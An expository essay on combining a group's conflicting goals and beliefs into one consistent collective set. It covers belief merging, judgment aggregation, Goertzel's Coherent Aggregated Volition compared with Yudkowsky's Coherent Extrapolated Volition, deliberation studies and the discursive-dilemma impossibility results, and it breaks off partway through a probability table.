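# Combining a group's goals and beliefs into one consistent set that stays close to its members

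## The problem and a small example

A group that has to act as one needs a single set of goals and beliefs. For example, the owners of a block of flats must agree on what to build, and a panel of economists must publish one forecast. Members rarely agree, and pooling everything they want and believe usually produces contradictions. Someone therefore has to construct a set that is consistent, short enough to use, and close to what each member wants and believes.

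Three fields of research bear on this task. Belief merging, a branch of logic and computer science, is the study of how to combine conflicting sources of information into one consistent body. Judgment aggregation concerns how a court or committee can turn its members' answers to connected questions into collective answers. Social choice theory, the oldest of the three, covers voting and how to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel combined these elements into one optimisation problem.

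### Terms

A *goal-and-belief set* contains everything one agent wants and holds true. The *profile* is the list of all the members' goal-and-belief sets, including duplicates, so if two members have identical sets, that set appears twice. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) defines profiles this way. Without duplicates, the list wouldn't show how many members hold a view.

A *constraint* is a statement that the collective set must respect whatever the members say. Some constraints are arithmetic. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes a panel that estimates a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, where GDP must equal output per worker times the number of workers. Other constraints come from budgets or physical space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the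 example of a city council that may be unable to fit both a car park and a playground into one area. Members can also disagree about the constraint itself. Dietrich and List handle this by adding a question about which constraint holds, and counting a set of answers as consistent if it obeys the constraint it names.

A set is *consistent* if everything in it and the constraint can be true, or satisfied, at once. In propositional logic, the simple logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", this means that at least one way of marking each basic statement true or false makes the whole set and the constraint true. The *collective set* is the single goal-and-belief set that the group ends up with, and a *merging operator* is a rule that produces one from any profile and any constraint. Among the conditions Konieczny and Pino Pérez set for such a rule, the most basic are that its result must respect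 the constraint and must be consistent whenever the constraint is. Merging is difficult only when the members' sets cannot all hold together with the constraint. When they can, the result must be exactly what the members jointly hold plus the constraint.

The fields differ in what they accept from a member. Dietrich and List assume that each member answers every question and that those answers obey the constraint. In belief merging, only the result must obey the constraint, so a member may leave a question open or ask for something the constraint excludes. Goertzel also lets a member's own set contradict itself, and lets one member hold several sets, each to some degree. This probably describes people more accurately, but the usual distance-based merging operators cannot use a self-contradictory set. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe a less common family of operators that can, because it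 compares a candidate with each of the member's statements separately before combining the results.

### Goertzel's proposal

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel splits the job of building a beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, into three problems. The machine has to pursue its goals rationally, it has to keep to the spirit of those goals while it learns and rewrites its own code, and the goals have to be ones whose pursuit benefits people. Coherent Aggregated Volition addresses only the third problem. Goertzel presents it as a more workable relative of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier idea of serving what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but he starts from what people want and believe now.

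His unit is the goal-and-belief set, which he shortens to "gobs". He joins the two halves because people usually state their goals in terms that depend on their beliefs. Someone who wants a safe neighbourhood may want more street lighting or fewer cars, depending on what she thinks makes a neighbourhood dangerous. Anyone who collected her goal without the belief would not know what they had collected. Goertzel then supposes a "gobs metric", a distance that gives a number for how far apart two such sets are. With these in hand, the task is to search for a set that scores as high as possible on four criteria:

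- logical consistency
- compactness, which is the shortness of the set in some stated language
- average similarity to the sets that the members hold
- the amount of evidence for the beliefs in the set

The first two make the result "coherent" in Goertzel's sense, and the third makes it approximate the group's "aggregate volition". The fourth concerns only beliefs. Goertzel wants a bias toward factual correctness that does not always override people's preferences and attitudes, because a person may have built goals around a false belief, and it is hard to tell how that person would react to the correct one.

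As it stands this is a recipe with quantities missing, and Goertzel lists what he left open:

- How to take the average. He suggests a power mean, whose exponent sets how much the largest distances count.
- Which model of computation to use in measuring compactness. A set that is short in one language may be long in another.
- Which logic to use in judging consistency.
- How to trade the criteria off. One could give them weights, or look for a Pareto optimum, here a set such that no alternative does better on one criterion without doing worse on another.
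- How to measure evidence.
- Which search method to use.

Goertzel regards this openness as an advantage. The method yields a family of possible goal systems, and he expects different groups to argue for different settings. Part of the original disagreement therefore becomes a disagreement about settings, and two groups could both apply the method faithfully and still give their machines different goals. His main reassurance is that people's metrics probably differ less than their goals and beliefs do, but he offers no evidence for this. He also suggests choosing the metric by the same procedure, as a compact one that is similar on average to the metrics the members favour. This requires assuming a distance between metrics, and Goertzel thinks that using the procedure again to choose that distance would be overkill.

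In *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, Goertzel has since argued for a less common choice, paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Each statement carries one value for the evidence in its favour and another for the evidence against it, and high values for both indicate a conflict rather than ignorance. He does not apply the idea to Coherent Aggregated Volition. If someone did, the collective set could keep some of the members' disagreements unresolved, which would make consistency easier to achieve but leave the hard choice to whoever has to act on the set.

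Goertzel told a reader in the comments under the post that all this is a sketch. He thought theorems about the method's benefits and limits might be possible, but he left them aside. He suggested starting with simple artificial agents whose goals and beliefs are explicit formulas of propositional logic, and warned that the results might not carry over to people. Much of the mathematics for that simplified case already existed. Konieczny and Pino Pérez had published their first requirements for merging operators in 1998 and added constraints the year after. Their theory covers consistency and closeness to the members but has no term for compactness or evidence.

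Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) restated the aim in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* as a reasonably compact, coherent and consistent set of values that is close to humanity's collective values. They also complained that readers mistook the idea for a plain average of opinions, and renamed it Coherent Blended Volition.

### Why the criteria conflict

Each criterion is easy to meet alone. An empty set is consistent and as short as possible, but it represents nobody. A set that contains every member's views leaves nothing out, but in most groups it is inconsistent. Making it consistent means deleting or changing some member's goal or belief, which moves the set away from that member.

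In *Governance as a complex, networked, democratic, satisfiability problem*, Hébert-Dufresne, Landry and colleagues (2024) model a population that must make several linked decisions. They score each outcome for coherence and satisfaction. Coherence measures how far the outcome respects the links between decisions. To calculate satisfaction, they write each decision as +1 for yes or −1 for no, multiply it by the population's average opinion on that question, and add up the products. In their example, 13 residents must decide what to do with some land. It can become a reservoir or public farmland but not both, and either use requires a rise in property tax. A majority supports each use, but a majority also opposes the tax rise.

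By this definition, satisfaction is highest when every decision goes the way the average opinion leans. When those decisions clash, the group has to reverse at least one of them, and each reversal lowers satisfaction by twice the size of the average opinion on that question. The loss is very small if opinion on that question is almost evenly split. If the population leans strongly on every question involved, any reversal lowers satisfaction substantially.

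The method of repair also matters. Goertzel had tried repairing inconsistent sets of beliefs in PLN, a probabilistic reasoning system, by replacing one belief at a time with another that fitted the rest better. The result was sometimes very far from the original set, even when a consistent set lay fairly close to it. He gives no figures, so this evidence is only anecdotal, but it is a reason to search directly for the nearest consistent set instead of fixing contradictions as they turn up.

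Favoring compactness tends to exclude uncommon wishes. Goertzel and Pitt imagine a man, Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians. They write that Coherent Aggregated Volition would drop this desire from humanity's collective set because it is presumably rare and has no place in the most compact and consistent model of human values. Few people would object to that, but compactness also counts against a rare wish that is harmless and means a great deal to the person who has it, because stating it takes extra words and leaving it out hardly changes an average over billions of people. Ed Porter, who commented on the 2010 post, raised the related concern that the four criteria leave out importance, although many people think it fair that something very important to a minority should sometimes outweigh a milder opposing wish of the majority. Goertzel agreed that the point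 mattered and left it for a fuller account.

Following the evidence can also move the combined set away from the members' views, since the best-supported belief on a question may be one that hardly anyone in the group holds.

### Four co-owners and three building projects

Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate merging with a case small enough to work through by hand. At a meeting of the co-owners of a block of flats, the chairman proposes three projects for the coming year: a swimming pool (S), a tennis court (T) and a private car park (P). He warns that building two or more of them will raise the rent significantly. Let I stand for the rent increase. (Owners do not normally pay rent, and in the version of the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is the yearly maintenance expenses that go up. The logic is the same.) The constraint is then

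((S and T) or (S and P) or (T and P)) → I

where the arrow means "if … then". It runs in one direction only. Two buildings force the increase, but the rent may also rise with one building or with none.

Four digits describe each outcome, in the order S, T, P, I, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, 1111 means that the group builds all three and the rent goes up, and 0010 means a car park alone at the present rent. There are 16 possible combinations. The constraint excludes the four with two or more buildings and no rent increase (1100, 1010, 0110 and 1110), so the group has to choose among the other twelve.

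| Member | Wants | Combinations that satisfy the member | Of these, allowed by the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, T and P; does not mind I | 1111, 1110 | 1111 |
| 2 | S, T and P; does not mind I | 1111, 1110 | 1111 |
| 3 | none of the four | 0000 | 0000 |
| 4 | T and P without I; no view on S | 1110, 0110 | none |

Members 1 and 2 hold identical sets, and both sets are counted. Neither member has a preference about the rent, so two combinations would suit them, but only one of these, 1111, meets the constraint.

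Member 3 shows why Goertzel keeps goals and beliefs together. He wants the lowest possible rent. He opposes all three projects because he believes that building even one will eventually raise the rent, whereas the chairman warned only about building two or more. The digits 0000 record his four answers but not the reasoning that connects them. If he came to believe that a single project would not raise the rent, he would have no reason to oppose building just one.

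Member 4 thinks the block really needs a tennis court and a car park, and does not want a high rent. These wishes are consistent on their own, but the chairman's rule makes them impossible to satisfy together, because building both a court and a car park raises the rent. Whatever the group decides, member 4 will have to give up the court, the car park or the present rent. Members 1 and 2 disagree with member 3 about every building, so the three of them could not all get their way even if the rent never changed.

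## Choosing which views to collect from members

Whoever collects the co-owners' views could record member 3's current preference, 0000. They could instead correct his belief that even one building would eventually raise the rent, and record that he would then accept 1000, 0100 or 0010 as readily as 0000. Or they could let the owners talk first and record what he wants at the end of the meeting.

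The choice affects how far apart the members are. Member 4 would be happy with 0110, a court and a car park at the present rent. This differs from 0000 on two of the four items but from 0100 or 0010 on only one, so correcting a single belief halves the distance between these two members. A merging operator accepts any of these inputs, and its mathematics does not determine which one to use.

### Idealised views

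Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin from what humanity would want under better conditions. In his example, a man called Fred must choose between two boxes and wants the diamond that is in one of them. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

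For humanity as a whole, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky adds the last condition because people change their minds around others, which a model of each person reasoning alone would miss. The AI would then look for wishes that the predicted people share.

In a second story about Fred, he has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts other people and that someone has to stop him. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up the justification. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger, even after he stops believing in such beings, and that a Fred with less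 hatred would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

He defines three quantities that affect how much weight such a prediction deserves, although he calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them:

- *Spread* is the unpredictability of the extrapolated wish. If the best anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread.
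- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, and you would complain if you did not get it.
- *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and it also reflects how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At a short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

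This distance is between a person and his own predicted self, not between two members' goal-and-belief sets. Box B is a short-distance volition. Sparing Steve is a medium-distance one, though Yudkowsky thinks people would call it short if they could routinely edit their own minds.

Yudkowsky combines people's volitions by weighing how strong and clear they are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Spread and distance also weaken the case for doing something faster than the case for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. Later in the essay, he moved these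 rules out of the core of the proposal because they might make it too hard for people to agree on replacing the procedure.

People's predicted wishes may agree more than their current ones, because more knowledge and thought would reduce disagreements that come from different guesses about facts or from poor reasoning. Yudkowsky also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He gives no data for these arguments, and he accepts that humanity may turn out to have no shared wishes of this kind, in which case the AI should stop instead of forcing an answer. Goertzel and Pitt see no strong reason to expect agreement. They point out that even equally intelligent people can differ in their ethics because they built up their beliefs from different experiences in a different order.

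In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel retells the second story with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is clever and sexy. The AI finds that she reminds him of his mother, and that he disapproves of marrying for sex appeal. It predicts that a Fred without this unconscious attraction would be disgusted with his earlier self, and concludes that he does not really want to marry her. The reasoning follows the same steps, but far fewer people would accept the result. The murder story makes the extrapolation look more reliable than it is, because most readers already think that Fred should not kill Steve.

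Goertzel also doubts that there is one future Fred to consult. A person with inconsistent traits could develop in many directions, depending on what happens to him and on small events in his own mind, and the present Fred might not recognise any of these future Freds as himself. Averaging them requires choosing a kind of average, and that choice, even the setting of one weighting parameter, could decide whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

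Yudkowsky's notion of spread, the divergence among the future Freds, partly answers this. Where they diverge, he wants the AI to leave the options open, so it would not need to average them. But the designers still have to decide how far to extrapolate and how much divergence is too much. Yudkowsky would let the procedure vary how far it extrapolates, and try a different order of evaluation, in search of a coherent answer. The free settings in Goertzel's method affect how a group combines its members' wishes, whereas the settings of an extrapolation also affect what each person is taken to want.

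Goertzel's remaining objection is about growth. Part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he does not love Susie in the right way. A machine that works this out first and arranges his world to fit takes something from him, even if its prediction is correct. Yudkowsky has some sympathy with this. He guesses that the AI should provide emergency help and leave people to decide their own futures, with direct votes taking over once people are wise enough. But he also thinks the AI would harm people if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. Fred would then have no way to contest the AI's prediction about him.

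The best reply to Goertzel is that people's present views contain mistakes and hatreds they would disown. If a compiler records only what people want today, the profile will include Fred's plan to kill Steve, although by Fred's own standards it should not. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about whole societies. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some practice that seems harmless now will probably appal our descendants. A collective set built from today's views could help preserve that practice.

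This is convincing for mistakes like the one about the boxes, where a single fact makes the difference and the person would agree at once. It is less convincing for Fred and Steve, where the answer depends on a prediction about a changed personality that nobody can check. Extrapolation also doesn't guarantee a kinder result. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of people would care about niceness even after extrapolation. The other 80% might then approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them. He calls this a real possibility, but refuses to write a list of rights into the starting procedure because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. His safeguard is an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and permits or stops it.

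Yudkowsky recommends much less extrapolation for a group without a superintelligence. Someone who wants to help a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for others' "own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to the friend. By this rule, the compiler may replace 0000 with the better-informed version only if member 3 accepts the correction when someone explains it to him.

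### Present views

Goertzel uses "volition" in the ordinary sense of what a person chooses. Fred's volition is therefore to kill Steve and marry Susie, and Coherent Aggregated Volition starts from both wishes. Nobody has to predict what a better Fred would want, and Fred can check the record himself. Goertzel also expects the collective set to change as people do, so if a society outgrows a prejudice, the prejudice would eventually drop out of the set. He admits that the set would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than an extrapolated one would.

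How many bad views the combined set includes depends on how common those views are. In a large population, Fred's plan to kill Steve would disappear because almost nobody shares it. Hatred of an unpopular minority could survive, since millions of people may share it and it takes few words to state. In Goertzel and Pitt's account, extrapolation removes a man's frequent wish to kill all Martians because he deeply aspires to be nonviolent, while aggregation removes it because it is rare. If most people had both the wish and the aspiration, there would still be a reason to remove the wish under extrapolation, but not under aggregation. Goertzel's criterion of evidence would help only where a hatred depends on a factual claim.

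As a modest improvement, Goertzel suggests measuring similarity to the goals and beliefs that people display in a reflective frame of mind. This would leave out what they want in a fit of rage or mania. He concedes that it falls far short of the reflection Yudkowsky has in mind. It also might not help Steve, since a calm Fred could still believe his own justification, and someone would have to decide which frames of mind count as reflective. Goertzel also suggests teaching people to reflect more before anyone collects their views. He thinks this would surely be a good idea, but it leaves the method unchanged.

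He is not very worried about starting from present views because he thinks people's goals and beliefs are already very similar, compared with all those a mind could have. That may well be true, but differences that are small by that standard can still matter to a group's decisions, as when four co-owners disagree about a swimming pool. The members' differences should be judged against the choices the group has to make.

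### Views after discussion

Discussion gives members a chance to correct their own views. Goertzel and Pitt take this approach in Coherent Blended Volition. They look for a "conceptual blend" of people's views rather than a point halfway between them. The term comes from Fauconnier and Turner's work on creativity. People form a blend by combining some key parts of existing ideas into a new one. A good blend is compact and resembles each of the original ideas, but also has its own character.

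Suppose the co-owners think of building a tennis court with parking underneath, at a price that would not raise the rent. None of the 16 combinations describes this project, so a merging operator that chooses among them could not select it. Discussion can change the options as well as the members' opinions of them.

Goertzel and Pitt word their test for accepting a blend in two ways. In the looser version, the parties must agree "to some extent" that the blend includes enough of the essential elements of their own views. In the stricter version, everybody must agree that it captures enough of the essence. LessWrong's summary, *Coherent Blended Volition*, uses the stricter version and describes a solution that no human would disagree with. Under that version, one person can block the result, and among billions of people someone almost certainly will. The looser version needs a rule for how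 many refusals are acceptable, which Goertzel and Pitt do not give.

In both versions the members judge whether the result is close enough to what they want, so no distance formula is needed. Member 4, who must lose one of the court, the car park and the present rent, would say whether the remaining two are enough. This respects what matters most to each person, but it rewards anyone who pretends to be hard to satisfy.

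Goertzel and Pitt point to Adam Kahane's book *Solving Tough Problems* (2004) for a way to reach such blends. The book describes work in South Africa towards a peaceful end to apartheid. People from opposing sides work out several possible futures together in great detail. This builds personal bonds, and the concrete situations help both sides move past abstract ideas that had kept them apart. The participants may also think of combinations that would not have occurred to people with only one point of view. South Africa is an impressive example, but without a comparison nobody can tell how much the scenarios contributed to the outcome.

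To do something similar with large populations, Goertzel and Pitt want internet tools that support long exchanges between people who would not normally meet, with moderators who keep the discussion civil. They also suggest the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts submit their views, a facilitator summarises them, and the experts respond in further rounds. They expect people in such discussions to do many of the kinds of extrapolation that Yudkowsky would have software do. This meets the objection about growth, because Fred hears the arguments and decides for himself whether to change his mind. It also takes a lot of time, and the result depends on who takes part and who speaks.

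### Whether discussion makes views easier to combine

A group's rankings are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, coal power is cheap and dirty, wind power is clean and expensive, and gas power is in between. People who judge them by cost and cleanliness may disagree about which is best, but nobody will rank gas last. When everyone's ranking fits the same line, majority votes between pairs of options cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the number of voters is odd and they are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

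In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) looked for this pattern in nine Deliberative Polls covering thirteen issues. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend in small moderated groups and question panels of experts and policy makers, then answer the original questions again. Six polls were about electricity in Texas, and the other three were about the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and tax-sharing in New Haven. Each poll had between 132 and 343 participants.

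The measure is the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one line. It rose by 0.101 on average, and the rise was statistically significant on nine of the thirteen issues, by approximate tests. The size of the change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received and on how much participants knew by the end:

| Prior public attention | Average share before | Change, all participants | Change, those who knew less at the end | Change, those who knew more at the end |
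|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (7 issues) | 0.486 | +0.141 | +0.133 | +0.209 |
| Moderate (3 issues) | 0.308 | +0.116 | +0.103 | +0.130 |
| High (3 issues) | 0.751 | −0.006 | −0.106 | +0.081 |

The last two columns leave out three of the low-attention issues because they had too few knowledge questions. The high-attention issues had only three options each, so the share could hardly fall below two thirds and had less room to rise. The pattern remains after a rough correction for this. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on sharing property-tax revenue among the towns around New Haven, a subject few people had thought much about.

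An experiment within the New Haven poll makes it more likely that the discussions caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half started with tax-sharing. In each group, most or all of the rise on tax-sharing came around the time the group discussed it.

Discussion can make people's rankings more single-peaked without bringing people closer to agreement. List and colleagues also found that first choices became more concentrated on only four of the thirteen issues, and that concentration fell on average. In one Texas poll about electricity policy, 112 of 156 first choices went to the same option before the weekend. Afterwards the most popular option had 79 of 225, although the share of rankings that fitted one line had risen from 0.374 to 0.496. The weekend had made a majority decision less likely to contradict itself, but had left more people without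 their first choice. Discussion can therefore help make a collective set consistent without bringing it closer to the members.

It can also change which option wins. On eight of the thirteen issues, the option that would beat every other in a majority vote was different after the weekend. In the Australian poll, first choices for a directly elected president fell from 170 to 67, while those for a president appointed by parliament rose from 69 to 209. A compiler who used the earlier views would have chosen a different kind of head of state for Australia than one who used the later views.

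These results apply only partly to sets of goals and beliefs, because participants ranked options on one issue at a time. Views that fit a line on each issue can still conflict across issues, as when members want both new buildings and low rent. Putting everyone on a single line may also exclude some concerns. For example, a line from cheap to clean power stations has no natural place for someone who judges them by the jobs they create.

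A later study, *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to the problem because it measures people's reasons and preferences together. Participants in 19 forums sorted statements about an issue by how much they agreed with them, and ranked a few policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculated how similar their reasons were and how similar their policy rankings were. The index is high when people with similar reasons rank the policies similarly and people with different reasons rank them differently, so a group can score high without consensus.

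The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and the average effect was 0.113 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The largest rise, from −0.07 to 0.49, was in a citizens' jury in Queensland on the future of a road through the Daintree rainforest. Before the discussion, the jurors did not realise how much they agreed on the underlying considerations, which Niemeyer and colleagues blame on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. In a Swedish study, the index rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys.

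An opening phase of group building made the most difference. In this phase participants might, for instance, draw up their own principles for the discussion. Without it, participants found complex issues harder to handle, and the prospect of influencing a real decision may even have made their reasoning worse. This is a concern for any group that discusses its goals in order to act on them. All 19 forums were in Western countries, and their organisers had designed them to encourage good discussion, so ordinary meetings may do less well.

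In computer simulations reported in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021), discussion tended to create irrational group preferences instead of removing them when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, replicated some of these results and built a model in which people revise their opinions according to how much they trust one another. Discussion in this model could reduce circular majorities, but Sahrani also proved that participants can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their views. When he fitted the model to data from America in One Room, a large deliberative experiment, trust based on ego explained the changes in opinion better than trust based on knowledge, so the best-informed participants may not be the most persuasive.

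A group could save its members time by having language models deliberate for them, but the models seem to benefit less from discussion than people do. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that discussions among language models given detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised Niemeyer's index by about 0.029, compared with about 0.099 for people. The models did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle. The gains shrank or turned into losses on abstract questions about values, which are the questions members are most likely to need help with.

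Using AI to guide a discussion among people, as Goertzel and Pitt suggested, has had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three people discussed how to allocate money to charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but participants clearly preferred having one, often because it summarised what everyone had said. A group may have good reasons to want a facilitator, but its members' satisfaction is not evidence that their views have become easier to combine.

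## Why voting on each item can produce a contradiction

Once a group has collected its members' views, the obvious way to combine them is to vote on one item at a time and keep whatever the majority accepts. This can produce a contradiction even when no member holds one. Take any two statements P and Q (P is not the car park here), together with the compound statement "P and Q", and suppose three members answer as follows:

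| Member | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's judgments are consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q, and rejects "P and Q". A and B accept P, A and C accept Q, and only A accepts both.

The same thing happens to the four co-owners if they count votes among those who have a view on each item:

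| Item | For | Against | No view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| Court | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | none | yes |
| Car park | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | none | yes |
| Rent increase | none | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | no |

The result is 1110, all three projects at the present rent, which the chairman's rule excludes. This case is messier than the one with A, B and C because member 4's own wishes break the rule. Those wishes are only part of the explanation, since majorities would still back a pool and a court without a rent increase if member 4 settled for the court alone. The result also depends on members 1 and 2 having left the rent open. If they are counted as accepting the increase that their three projects require, the vote on the rent is tied two to two, and the owners could break the tie in favour of the increase to make the result consistent.

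### From courts to groups in general

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces problems of this kind back to Poisson in 1837, but modern interest began in 1986 with two legal scholars, Kornhauser and Sager. In their standard example, three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Suppose the judges think like A, B and C. If they vote directly on liability, they find the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If they vote on the two underlying questions and draw the conclusion from the results, they find the defendant liable. Kornhauser later named this the *doctrinal paradox*. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) recalls that he and Sager admitted they had no clear understanding of what a court should do about it. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) finds the same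 pattern in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case that turned partly on whether a confession was voluntary.

In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that the problem can arise without a court or a legal doctrine, and he called the general version the *discursive dilemma*. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would support the sacrifice if and only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so every point has majority support but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. The problem can also build up over time. A party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then find in September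 that most members oppose cutting any other spending.

One reader of the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* objected that this isn't paradoxical, because "the majority" is a different set of people each time. That is correct, but it doesn't help a group that needs one set of answers to act on. Another reader suggested using probabilities instead of yes and no, but conceded that the average of two products generally differs from the product of two averages. Dietrich and List show the same gap in their panel of three economists. The economists' estimates of output per worker average €103,000 and their estimates of the workforce average 30 million, which implies a GDP of €3,090 billion, but their GDP estimates average about €3,016 billion. The medians also conflict, since those for output per worker and workforce imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while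 the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. Yet each economist's own figures multiply correctly.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. They considered every possible rule for turning members' answers into group answers, on any list of items that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". They set four conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any combination of members' answers, as long as each member's own answers are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
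- *Collective rationality*: the group's answers are also complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them. Complete means that the group accepts either each statement or its negation.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap answers with one another.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer on an item depends only on the members' answers to that item, and depends on them in the same way for every item.

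No rule satisfies all four, as the answers of A, B and C show. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" each have two supporters. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect on every item. The group must therefore accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q" while rejecting P, which is also a contradiction.

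The argument extends to larger groups with an odd number of members if we add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so the argument still works. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept "P and Q" and half its negation, and the rule would have to accept both or neither. The proof does not depend on the threshold, so requiring two thirds or unanimity does not help as long as the group must answer every question.

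### Which lists of items are at risk

A set of statements is *minimally inconsistent* if they cannot all be true but removing any one would make the rest consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a result, due to Dietrich and List and to Nehring and Puppe, that majority voting on each item can produce a contradiction if and only if the list of items contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more statements. Two contradictory statements cannot both win, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to believe both, but three majorities may have no member in common. The co-owners' list contains such a set of three, because they can have any two of a pool, a court and no rent increase, but not all three.

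A stronger theorem drops the demand that the rule treat all items alike. It keeps *independence*, which means that the group's answer on an item depends only on the members' answers to that item. It also requires the group to adopt any set of answers that all members share, and replaces anonymity with the much weaker demand that no single member always gets his way. Dietrich and List, and also Dokow and Holzman, built on Nehring and Puppe's work to prove that no rule can meet these conditions, along with universal domain and collective rationality, if the list of items has two properties:

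- It contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent if two of its statements are replaced with their negations.
- Every item leads to every other through a chain of conditional implications, in which one answer forces the next once certain other answers are fixed.

Rankings of three or more options have both properties, so the theorem includes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 result that no acceptable rule can combine people's rankings.

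This stronger theorem doesn't apply to the co-owners because, under the chairman's rule, accepting a higher rent doesn't require them to accept or reject anything else. Suppose they require three votes out of four for each building but only two for a rent increase. If two buildings pass, at least two owners must have voted for both. Those two must also accept the increase, so it passes as well. The result is therefore always consistent as long as each owner's answers are.

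The outcome can still be wasteful. If members 1 and 2 accept the increase and member 4 settles for the court alone, the court gets three votes, and the pool, the car park and the increase get two each. The owners would build one tennis court and pay a higher rent that the chairman's rule did not require. If the rule raised the rent when the owners built two or more projects, and only then, the stronger theorem would apply and only a dictatorship would meet its conditions.

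Dietrich and List's 2026 theorem extends the impossibility to numerical questions, such as the economists' GDP forecast. It requires consistency, equal treatment of members, independence, and that the group's answer not change when one more member adopts it. Plain averaging fails this last condition. If half a group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but it rises if someone switches from 10 to 15. Dietrich and List think this condition and independence are the easiest to question. Independence means ignoring what the experts think about productivity and employment when settling the panel's view of GDP, which seems odd. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) gives another version, for judgments about what is possible or necessary.

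### How often majorities contradict each other

These theorems show that a contradiction can occur, not that it is common. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated its probability for a conclusion that holds exactly when P and Q both do. He assumed that members form their views independently of one another, and that everyone has the same chances of accepting both premises, only P, only Q, or neither. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion:

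| Chance of accepting both / only P / only Q / neither | 3 members | 11 | 51 | 201 | 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 9 | 22 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
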